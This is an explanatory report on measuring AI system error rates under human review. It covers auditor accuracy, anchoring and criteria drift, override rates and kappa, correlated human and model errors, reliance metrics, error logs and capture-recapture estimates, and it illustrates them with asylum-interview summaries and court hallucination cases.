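If nobody knows d, the share of errors the auditor catches, the team can't determine p, the AI's error rate, from a single grade per draft. Suppose f, the share of correct drafts she wrongly flags, is 2%. A measured error rate of 4.8% then fits an AI error rate of 3% with an auditor who catches every error, 10% with one who catches 30%, or 28% with one who catches 12%. To tell which is right, the team has to test the auditor on cases whose answers it has established separately. These cases must be recent and contain the kinds of error the system makes now, because an auditor's score on wrong dates is little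 guide to how well she finds omissions.

### Labels anchored to the AI's answer

An auditor who reads the AI's summary before the transcript is likely to check the facts in the summary and give less thought to the facts it leaves out. Her label is then anchored, meaning the summary has influenced the standard used to test it.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that measured how an AI's answers influence people's judgements. On each of 300 trials, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had made biased, and could change their own. Even though they had already answered, participants changed their answer on 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% of those in which it agreed.

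If an auditor gave way equally often, her detection rate would fall from 60% to 40% and her false-alarm rate from 2% to 1.3%, and she would measure a 5% AI error rate as 3.3%. The rate for sad and happy faces may not apply to asylum interviews, where she can point to a line in the transcript. Some of her changes would be improvements, since she should give way when she has misread a page. But a label she changes after seeing the AI's answer is no longer independent evidence about that answer.

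Hiding the system's answer from auditors on audit days may not be enough if they work with the system the rest of the time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments with a simulated medical image task. In one of them, people who had worked with a biased system's recommendations repeated its errors once they worked alone.

### Standards that change while people grade

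*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that grading itself changes the standard. Nine software practitioners marked a language model's attempts to pick out the names in tweets as good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen built automatic tests from their grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output in which one of the listed names was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most were. An output with four proper nouns out of five would have failed at the start and passed at the end.

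Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they grade outputs. They argue that people need criteria to grade, but also need to grade to discover what their criteria are. A better criterion helps someone building a product, but in monitoring it means that new grades can't be reliably compared with earlier ones. This is especially a problem when people relax a rule to fit what the model usually does. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. That would have been the right choice for tracking reliability over time, but not for improving the tool.

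The study's results about the AI are out of date, since EvalGen relied on GPT-4, which later models have overtaken. The finding about people depends less on the model, but it comes from short sessions in which the participants were still inventing their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because these depended on the outputs that people happened to see. A team that has used the same marking form for a year may well have more stable criteria.

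Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, followed graders for longer. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a human and appeared in both rounds, and the participants did not know it would return. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). Chance could explain this rise, so the result does not establish the drift stated in the title.

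The inconsistency of individual raters is much clearer. Agreement between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of view. They had also adjusted their AI system to the first round's ratings, and its second-round ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared when they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's ratings. Subtracting such a noisy figure could hide a real gain as well as remove a false one, but without the repeated idea there would have been no reason to doubt the improvement.

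### When errors become rare

A standard can also become stricter as the work improves. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical requests, and the effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist.

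An auditor does the equivalent when she starts marking clumsy phrasing as an error once serious mistakes have become rare. Suppose the AI error rate p falls from 10% to 5% and her detection rate stays at 60%. If her false-alarm rate meanwhile rises from 2% to 5%, the measured error rate stays at about 7.8%, and the team sees no improvement.

Later research has found that rare targets often have the opposite effect. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, tend to become more reluctant to report it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite studies in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40%. According to their review, the direction of the effect depends largely on whether people learn if each answer was right. They tend to narrow the category when they get this feedback and to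 widen it when they don't, as Levari's participants did.

The widening also looks weaker in realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe the widening in *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesions, as weak. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which used images of blood cells, they report no significant shift among novices or experts when there was no feedback. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a target. *Hip fracture or not?* reports that novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when they were common.

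None of these tasks resembles comparing a summary with an interview, so the team can't use them to predict what a particular auditor will do. Her standard is more likely to widen if she hears nothing about her accuracy, and she is more likely to miss errors if a supervisor gives her feedback on every grade. The team has to measure her d and f rather than assume that a fall in p doesn't change them.

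### When people adopt the AI's view

Writing with an AI system that argues for one side can move people's opinions towards that side. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way.

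Most participants did not notice the slant in the suggestions. Only 10% called the suggestions unbalanced when they matched the participant's own opinion, and 30% did when they opposed it. Haste explained only part of the assistant's influence, because people who spent four to six minutes on the post also wrote more in line with the suggestions, though to a lesser degree.

GPT-3 is obsolete, and the researchers deliberately gave it a strong bias, but later work supports the basic result. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and its topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

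Jakesch and colleagues asked participants for their opinions soon after the writing task, so they did not show that the shift lasts. These experiments also measured opinions on public questions rather than standards of accuracy, so they only make it plausible that reviewers' standards could shift in the same way. Reviewers who spend years editing one system's summaries may come to regard the kinds of facts it usually includes as the ones that matter. If they then write the marking form, the measured AI error rate will fall because the standard has moved towards the system's output.

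### What independent labels cost

The best protection against anchoring is for the auditor to list the important facts from the transcript before she opens the summary, as the previous section suggested. If the software locks her list and keeps both grades whenever she changes one, the team can see how often she changes her mind after reading the summary. This takes time, since Home Office staff without the AI tool needed roughly 70 minutes per transcript, and at that pace 200 labels a month would take about 230 hours.

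Blind adjudication reduces the effect of one person's mistakes. Two auditors grade the same summary separately, and a third person settles any disagreement without knowing who gave which grade or what the reviewer decided. Suppose 10 of 200 summaries are wrong, and each auditor catches 60% of the wrong summaries and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 12 summaries. The team then needs about 412 readings (some 480 hours) instead of 200.

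If the adjudicator is always right, adding the second auditor raises the detection rate from 60% to 84%. The other 16% of wrong summaries never reach her, because both auditors passed them. This is verification bias again, and she can estimate its size only if the team also sends her a random sample of the summaries the auditors agreed on. If both auditors tend to overlook the same kind of omission, the second reading will add less, and may add nothing.

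A team can check whether the standard has moved by mixing old cases, unmarked, into new batches, as Zhang and colleagues did. The old summaries have not changed, so a lasting change in their grades must come from the auditors or their instructions. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, the team needs about 40 wrong summaries in each period to detect a fall in d from 60% to 30%. A random sample of old cases would contain too few, so the team has to choose summaries that an earlier adjudication found wrong.

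Testing whether an auditor has changed by having her regrade only cases she once marked as wrong would create a false alarm. If she catches any given error 60% of the time, her detection rate would appear to fall from 100% to about 60% even though she has not changed, because the cases were chosen from errors she had already caught. A fair comparison uses two later rounds of blind grading, such as one in June and one in December.

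Adding old cases to test the auditor can change the mix of cases she sees. A monthly batch of 200 summaries with a 5% error rate contains about 10 wrong ones, so adding 10 old wrong ones almost doubles the share of errors. Experiments on rare targets suggest that this could itself change how she judges. Adding 190 correct old summaries as well would restore the balance but double her workload. A compromise that takes less work is to add a few wrong cases a month, though collecting 40 will then take a long time. The team also has to remove dates and other signs of age, and wait long enough for her to forget the cases.

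When an organisation changes the standard on purpose, as with the medical-evidence rule in the first section, auditors can grade the last sample before the change under both rules, with no need for blind re-grading. If 2% fail under the old rule and 6% under the new one, the rule change alone raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points. Shankar and colleagues likewise suggest that people reassess outputs after updating their criteria. Auditors must grade a whole sample a second time at every change, which gives teams a reason to change the form rarely and in large steps.

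### Omissions that no rubric lists

These checks all compare one human judgement with another, so they can't reveal an error that everyone involved has always missed. Suppose an applicant asks the interpreter four times to repeat a question, and the summary records only the final answer. Officials who used to read whole transcripts might have wondered whether the applicant and interpreter understood each other. The marking form covers names, dates, events and medical evidence, and the summary has all of them. Two independent auditors pass it, and they pass it again when it returns a year later as an old case.

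In Shankar and colleagues' study, people discovered new criteria by looking at bad outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. An omission isn't visible in the output, so a grader has no reason to look for one if the page seems complete. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* sometimes rewarded outputs for looking complete.

A team can look for such gaps by asking someone to read a few transcripts without the summary or the form and write down every question each interview raises. The team can also check files from before the AI system, which contain the questions officials asked then. This work is slow and doesn't produce an error rate. It also depends on readers who would still think to ask about the interpreter, and the office may have few of them left after several years of AI summaries.

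## What disagreement between people and AI does and does not show

A reviewer and an AI system can agree on a wrong answer, and they will do so more often as the reviewer comes to rely on the AI's draft. The amount of disagreement between them is therefore not a reliable measure of accuracy, even though the record of reviewers' corrections covers all 2,000 of the month's summaries, while auditors can label perhaps 200.

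### The override rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. If reviewers override exactly the drafts they mark as wrong, then:

override rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

This is the previous section's formula for the measured error rate, with the reviewer in the auditor's place. With the launch figures (p = 10%, d = 80%, f = 2%), the override rate is 9.8%. Any one of the four changes below would lower it to 5.9%.

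| | p | d | f | Override rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| The AI system improves | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Long, difficult interviews stop arriving | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers check less carefully | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Reviewers come to judge as the AI does | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

The escape rate has either halved or more than doubled, and the override rate is the same in both cases. Breaking the figures down by kind of interview would help to show whether the AI system has improved or the work has become easier. It is harder to tell whether reviewers are checking carelessly or have changed their standard. A reviewer who has been skimming will find more errors if she gets more time, but one who no longer thinks a summary needs to mention the applicant's injuries will pass a summary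 that omits them, however long she spends on it.

Reviewers also change drafts that contain no error, for instance to improve the wording. Unless the software records a reason for each change, these edits count as overrides and can hide a fall in the number of errors reviewers correct.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It looks high whenever errors are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement, A, with the agreement E that would arise if each rater kept her own rate of flagging but chose cases independently of the other:

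kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two auditors each mark 3% of summaries as wrong and agree on 95%. They would agree on 94.2% by chance (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03), so kappa is (95 − 94.2)/(100 − 94.2), or about 0.14. If each had marked half of the summaries as wrong and they had still agreed on 95%, kappa would be 0.90.

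The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which summaries contain errors, since each auditor marks 30 of 1,000 summaries as wrong but only 5 are marked by both. Kappa is misleading when a team uses it to follow the auditors over time, because it also depends on how common errors are. For example, two auditors might each catch 80% of wrong summaries, flag 2% of correct ones and make their mistakes independently. If the AI error rate falls from 10% to 1%, their raw agreement rises from 93% to 96%, while their kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.22. The auditors judge exactly as before, but the team could conclude from raw agreement that they have improved, or from kappa that they have become much worse. It is safer to report the counts behind both figures: how many cases both auditors flagged, how many each flagged alone, and how many neither flagged.

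The same arithmetic applies when one rater is an AI system. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models, each 90% accurate, will agree on at least 81% of cases by chance.

### How shared mistakes lower disagreement

Disagreement is easiest to analyse on a yes/no task, such as deciding whether an applicant reported an injury. Let a be the person's error rate, b the AI system's error rate, and c the share of cases that both get wrong. If both are right, they give the same answer. If both are wrong, they also give the same answer, since there is only one wrong answer to give. They therefore disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens to the person alone in a − c of cases and to the AI alone in b − c:

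disagreement = a + b − 2c

Now suppose the person and the AI are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases, and they disagree in 18%. If the person instead copies the AI's answer on a random half of the cases, she repeats its errors there, and the counts per 1,000 cases change as follows.

| | Independent errors | Person copies the AI on half |
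|---|---|---|
| Only the person wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Only the AI wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Disagreement | 18% | 9% |

The person and the AI disagree half as often in the second column as in the first, though each is still 90% accurate. A second opinion is now less useful, because even if a faultless adjudicator settled every disagreement, 55 errors would remain, compared with 10 in the first column. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, since the share of wrong answers among cases where the two agree rises from 1.2% to 6.0%.

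People tend to treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it largely repeats what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this "correlation neglect". In its model, the value of the advice depends on how much it overlaps with what the person already knows, as well as on the AI's accuracy.

The formula implies that disagreement can't exceed a + b, the sum of the two error rates. If a person and an AI disagree on 18% of yes/no cases, their error rates must therefore add up to at least 18%. Low disagreement doesn't show that the error rates are low, since both could be wrong on the same 40% of cases and never disagree. On tasks with several possible wrong answers, disagreement can be higher than the formula gives, because two wrong answers may differ.

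A large experiment found a pattern close to the copying example. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited online. The items ranged from factual questions to whether an AI agent had behaved deceptively. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. Without AI help, the human answer was wrong on 37.5% of items, and the answer from Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Exactly one was therefore wrong on 28.2%.

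Other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, before they chose. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as the 62.5% for raters who worked without Sonnet's answers. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong in the researchers' own test, their accuracy was much lower, 20.6% compared with 36.7%, and on the items it got right, it was 7.3 points higher. These figures imply that the share of items on which either the rater or Sonnet was wrong, but not both, fell from 28% to about 18%.

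Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. For two of the eight sets of items, Sonnet could search the web when it was tested but not when it advised the raters. Even so, the result shows that an overall accuracy figure may be a poor measure of whether people still correct the AI.

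### Recording the reviewer's answer first

When a reviewer accepts a wrong answer from an AI, an ordinary log doesn't show whether the AI misled her or she would have made the same mistake alone. The software can tell these apart if it asks for her answer before showing the AI's, then lets her revise. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance using such a first answer because it provides a baseline for what the person could do without advice.

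First answers also help explain a falling override rate. If reviewers' first answers differ from the AI's as often as before but their final answers differ less often, the reviewers are deferring to the AI more. If their first answers also agree with the AI's more often than before, the AI may have improved, the cases may have become easier, or the reviewers may have learned to judge as the AI does. The team still needs reference labels to distinguish between these explanations.

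With labels, the team can sort every disagreement into one of four outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes these outcomes, following an earlier scheme by Schemmer and colleagues.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
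| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the outcomes:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

In the 1,000 cases with independent errors, only the AI is wrong in 90. The reviewer keeps her own answer in 63 of those, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. In another 90 only she is wrong, and she adopts the AI's answer in 72, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. Her final errors are the 27 cases where she gave up a right answer, the 18 where she kept a wrong one and the 10 where both were wrong. Her error rate is therefore 5.5%, compared with 10% for either of them alone. A team needs both reliance rates, because if she followed the AI every time, her relative AI reliance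 would be 100% but her relative self-reliance would be zero and her error rate 10%.

In the other 820 cases, her first answer already matches the AI's. She will normally keep it whether she trusted the AI, trusted herself or ignored the advice, so these cases don't show how much she relies on the AI, and neither rate includes them. But they include the 10 joint errors, and seeing the AI agree may stop her from checking the transcript again.

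The method also has practical limits. A self-reliance rate based on 90 cases is imprecise, because 63 out of 90 is compatible with a true rate of 60% to 78%. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of cases, 18 in 1,000 would count towards the rate. Giving an unaided first answer also takes as long as working without the tool, so a team could realistically do this only for a random sample.

Asking people for a first answer may change how they use AI advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice when they had to commit to a decision before seeing it. Over-reliance in the sample may therefore be lower than in ordinary work. Von Felten and colleagues, whose 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with AI advice, noted that repeated use could also affect the answers people gave before they saw the advice.

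### Measured over- and under-reliance

Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define it differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes. Under the traditional definition, a person over-relies whenever she accepts wrong advice. In the worked example, the reviewer ends up with 37 of the AI's 100 wrong answers, so the traditional rate is 37%. The four-outcome scheme excludes the 10 cases she would have got wrong anyway, which gives 27 out of 90, or 30%. The labels can also conflict. A table in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is appropriate reliance under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

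Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so they provide little evidence about people who review AI output for a living. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a trivia tournament with 16 AI systems. In the part of the game that tested reliance, a team of people agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then settled on a joint answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

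Gor and colleagues report that the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right AI answer, and that a wrong AI answer misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right. Both figures are low, but the 1.7% may not be comparable with the 30% above, which counts only cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers describe the 1.7% as a share of all cases with a right first answer, which may include cases where the AI was also right.

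The averages also don't show the effect of agreement. When one AI teammate confirmed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. In about half of all cases, the team had no first answer or little confidence in it. It then nearly always took an AI's answer, which was wrong about a quarter of the time. The four-outcome scheme doesn't count these errors as over-reliance when the team had no answer of its own.

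What the software displays also affects how much people rely on it. Jain and colleagues had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model, with help from an AI fact-checker. People over-relied on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but relied on it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This suggests that a team that records first answers could show the reviewer the relevant transcript pages before she answers, as long as the AI's conclusion stays hidden. But if the AI chose those pages, her answer would no longer be fully independent of it.

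All these measures assume a single piece of advice that a person can accept or reject. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, argue that this assumption fails when somebody works with an AI tool over many exchanges. They instead estimate how many steps the person would have needed without the tool and calculate the share the tool saved. In a test with 40 programmers, the average share was 45% under a one-hour limit and 31% under a four-hour limit. The proportion of AI-written code the programmers kept did not differ significantly between the groups. The estimate depends on an AI-generated guess about how an average user would have worked, and it measures how much people delegate, not whether the results are correct.

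### When models make the same mistakes

Comparing two AI systems is cheaper than asking a person for a second opinion, but the same formula applies, and models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

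As models improve, disagreement between them can fall faster than their errors do. If two models each get 5% of yes/no cases wrong, including 4% that both get wrong, they disagree on only 2%.

Later studies found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

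Some of this overlap comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement on wrong answers depends on how tempting each question's wrong options are. Two otherwise unrelated models may choose the same tempting wrong option, so comparing their agreement with the 33% baseline makes them look more alike than they are. Whatever the cause of the overlap, a team that relies on a second model will miss the shared error.

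A single model's agreement with itself is also weak evidence that its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which 53 people had models answer difficult questions 50 times each. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4.1, so the error rate is out of date, but a model can still keep repeating the same mistake.

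People make a better second opinion than another model does, provided they answer independently. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of unassisted people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Instructing a model to make different errors from people does not seem to work reliably. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested such instructions on forecasting tasks, for example by asking the model to argue against the human reasoning. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative.

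### Using disagreement to choose cases

Disagreement is useful for finding errors because at least one side must be wrong (unless the question has several acceptable answers). In the example with independent errors, the AI is wrong in half of the 180 disagreements but in only a tenth of all 1,000 cases. An auditor who examines 100 disagreements will therefore find about 50 AI errors, compared with about 10 in 100 random cases. She can also check whether disagreements cluster around one interpreting service or one kind of question. A sudden rise or fall in the override rate is a reason to read the files.

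Disagreement does not show which side is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and models, with several rules for choosing automatically between the human and the AI answer. Even the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources. Jain and colleagues had more success in fact-checking, where they gave people the 280 sentences out of 1,918 on which the AI was least confident, raising overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain depended on the confidence score tracking the AI's accuracy fairly well and on people doing better than the AI on those sentences. A team needs reference labels to verify either condition.

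To estimate the AI error rate, the auditor also has to examine a random sample of the agreements and weight each group's error rate by the group's size. If she finds 50 AI errors in 100 disagreements and 1 in 100 agreements, the estimate is 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1%, or 9.8%. One error in 100 sampled agreements is compatible with about 2 to 45 joint errors among all 820. If the reviewer had copied the AI on half of the cases, the auditor would expect to find about 6 errors in 100 agreements instead of 1. In both situations, an audit of only the disagreements would find the AI wrong in half of them.

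## Error logs, incident reports and user complaints

Auditors find some errors through spot checks. Others come to light by accident, when an official notices that a summary contradicts a letter in the file or an applicant's lawyer complains. Many organisations record these accidental discoveries and track the monthly total, but that total depends on how likely people are to notice and report errors, as well as on how many errors there are.

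### What a log entry should contain

A log is most useful if it has an entry for every case, including cases where nobody found anything wrong. The software can fill in most of the fields, and the team adds to the entry if an error is found later. The example entry below is invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Interview 4417, 52 pages, with interpreter | Separates harder cases from a worse AI system |
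| Model and prompt version | Model C, prompt 12 | Shows whether errors began with an update |
| AI output | The full draft, as the reviewer saw it | Lets an auditor grade it later |
| Reviewer | R7 | Allows comparison of one person's work over time |
| Decision | Accepted with changes | Gives the override rate |
| Time spent | 11 minutes | Reveals reviews too short for the reading they require |
| Correction | Year of arrest changed from 2019 to 2017 | Separates a corrected fact from a reworded sentence |
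| Error type | Wrong date | Shows which mistakes are becoming more common |
| Severity | Could affect the decision | Keeps serious errors visible among trivial ones |
| How the error came to light | Reviewer, 3 March | Separates more errors from more checking |

People tend not to record how each error was found, and without that information the total number of errors in a log is hard to interpret. If a team doubles its random audits from 200 summaries a month to 400, it will find about twice as many errors, and the work will seem to have become worse unless the log shows which errors came from audits.

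The fields are often stored in different places. The draft may be in the vendor's system, the correction in the case file and the complaint in a shared mailbox. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops described logging across such systems as difficult. The simplest remedy is to record the same case number in all of them.

### What a count leaves out

The number of errors in a log is the product of three things:

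logged errors = cases × errors per case × share of errors that somebody logs

Suppose the team passes on 2,000 summaries in March, 2% of them contain an error, and people later report a quarter of those errors. The log will contain 10 reports. If it contains 5 in June, the team may have passed on half as many summaries or made errors half as often, or people may have reported half as large a share of the errors. The error rate could also have doubled to 4%, if the number of summaries stayed the same and people reported only one error in sixteen.

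A log with an entry for every case gives the denominator, the number of cases. The share of errors that people report is much harder to establish. The earlier spot check found 4 errors in 200 summaries, which implies about 40 among all 2,000, so 10 reports would be a quarter of them. But the interval around that estimate runs from 16 errors to 100, so the share could be from 10% to about 60%.

### How much voluntary reports miss

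Hospitals have measured how much staff reports miss by comparing them with a systematic search of the same patients' records. In *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) examined the records of 795 patients admitted to three American hospitals in October 2004. They looked for adverse events, meaning injuries from medical care that required extra monitoring or treatment, or caused death. Reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote, and investigated any they found. Doctors then confirmed the events.

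This search found 354 adverse events. An automatic screen of the hospitals' discharge codes found 35, and the staff's voluntary reports contained 4, or 1% of the 393 events in total. The voluntary reports included none of the eight events in the most severe category, death.

All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so a general lack of interest in safety is an unlikely explanation. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the record search and paid for part of the study, and all the study's authors had ties to the institute. The researchers counted injuries whether or not anybody could have prevented them, so the 1% is not the share of mistakes that staff concealed. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl, 2014), a four-year study, found that 6% of the events identified by a similar search were in the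 voluntary reporting system.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for AI errors. Workshop participants in Rao and colleagues' report gave reasons to expect under-reporting. They said that people lack incentives to report incidents and that knowledge of incidents depends heavily on news coverage. One expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Those affected may also not know that they can report a problem. But a team can't use the hospital figures to multiply its 10 reports by 17 or 100, since the share of errors reported depends on who can see the error and how burdensome reporting is for them.

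### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of errors, including those nobody found, from the overlap between two independent checks. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them reappear in a second catch.

Suppose two auditors separately check the same batch of drafts. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second auditor found 20 of the first one's 40 errors, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. Her 30 errors are then about half of the total:

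total errors ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

One auditor found 40 errors and the other found 30, including 20 that both found. Together they found 50 different errors, and an estimated 10 or so remain that neither found. Allowing for chance, the total could be from 50 to about 70.

The estimate is too low if the auditors tend to miss the same errors. For example, the batch might also contain 40 omissions that both auditors overlook because they read the AI's summary before the transcript. They would still find 40 and 30 errors with 20 in common, so the formula would still give 60, although the true total would be 100.

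The problem remains when the auditors find some errors of every kind. Suppose the work contains 50 wrong dates and 50 omissions, and each auditor catches 80% of the wrong dates and 20% of the omissions. Each finds 50 errors, and 34 of these are shared (32 dates and 2 omissions), so together they find 66. The formula gives a total of about 74, implying that they missed 8 errors, when they missed 34. Applying it to each kind of error separately gives 50 dates and 50 omissions, which is correct, but the estimate for omissions rests on just two shared finds. If the auditors had happened to share three, it would have been 33.

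Other faults make the estimate too high. If one auditor concentrates on dates and the other on omissions, they find few of the same errors, and the formula underestimates the share of errors each auditor detects. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 5 of the 40 errors and 5 of the 30 were correct statements that only one auditor had marked, the estimated total should have been about 44.

A team also can't use reviewers' corrections and user complaints as the two checks. Users complain about errors in the final summaries, which are the errors reviewers didn't correct. The two lists would therefore have almost nothing in common, however good reviewers and users were at finding errors.

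### Court filings as a count without a denominator

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that an AI system made up, typically citations of cases that don't exist. The database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, when Vaquill, a software vendor, consulted it on 12 October 2026.

A false citation normally enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision. He describes the full set of fake citations as "necessarily wider". If each step let through half of the false citations that reached it, the database would contain an eighth of the total.

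The total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down* (2025) considers whether people have become better at identifying cases, but asks why, if so, nobody has found many more from 2023 and 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), about 90% of the decisions known at the end of 2025 dated from that year. This is good evidence against the rise being due to a more thorough search of old decisions. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that judges and opposing lawyers have become more alert, because a false citation that nobody noticed in 2023 would not have led to a decision that a later search could find.

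More recent figures seem to conflict. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. Yet *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) describes research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the first-quarter count was exceptionally high. The database grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October, but some of the additions may be old decisions. As with the appeals in the earlier example, the delay alone may make recent quarters look low. The fall may also mean that lawyers are checking their citations more carefully, or that judges have stopped remarking on a familiar problem.

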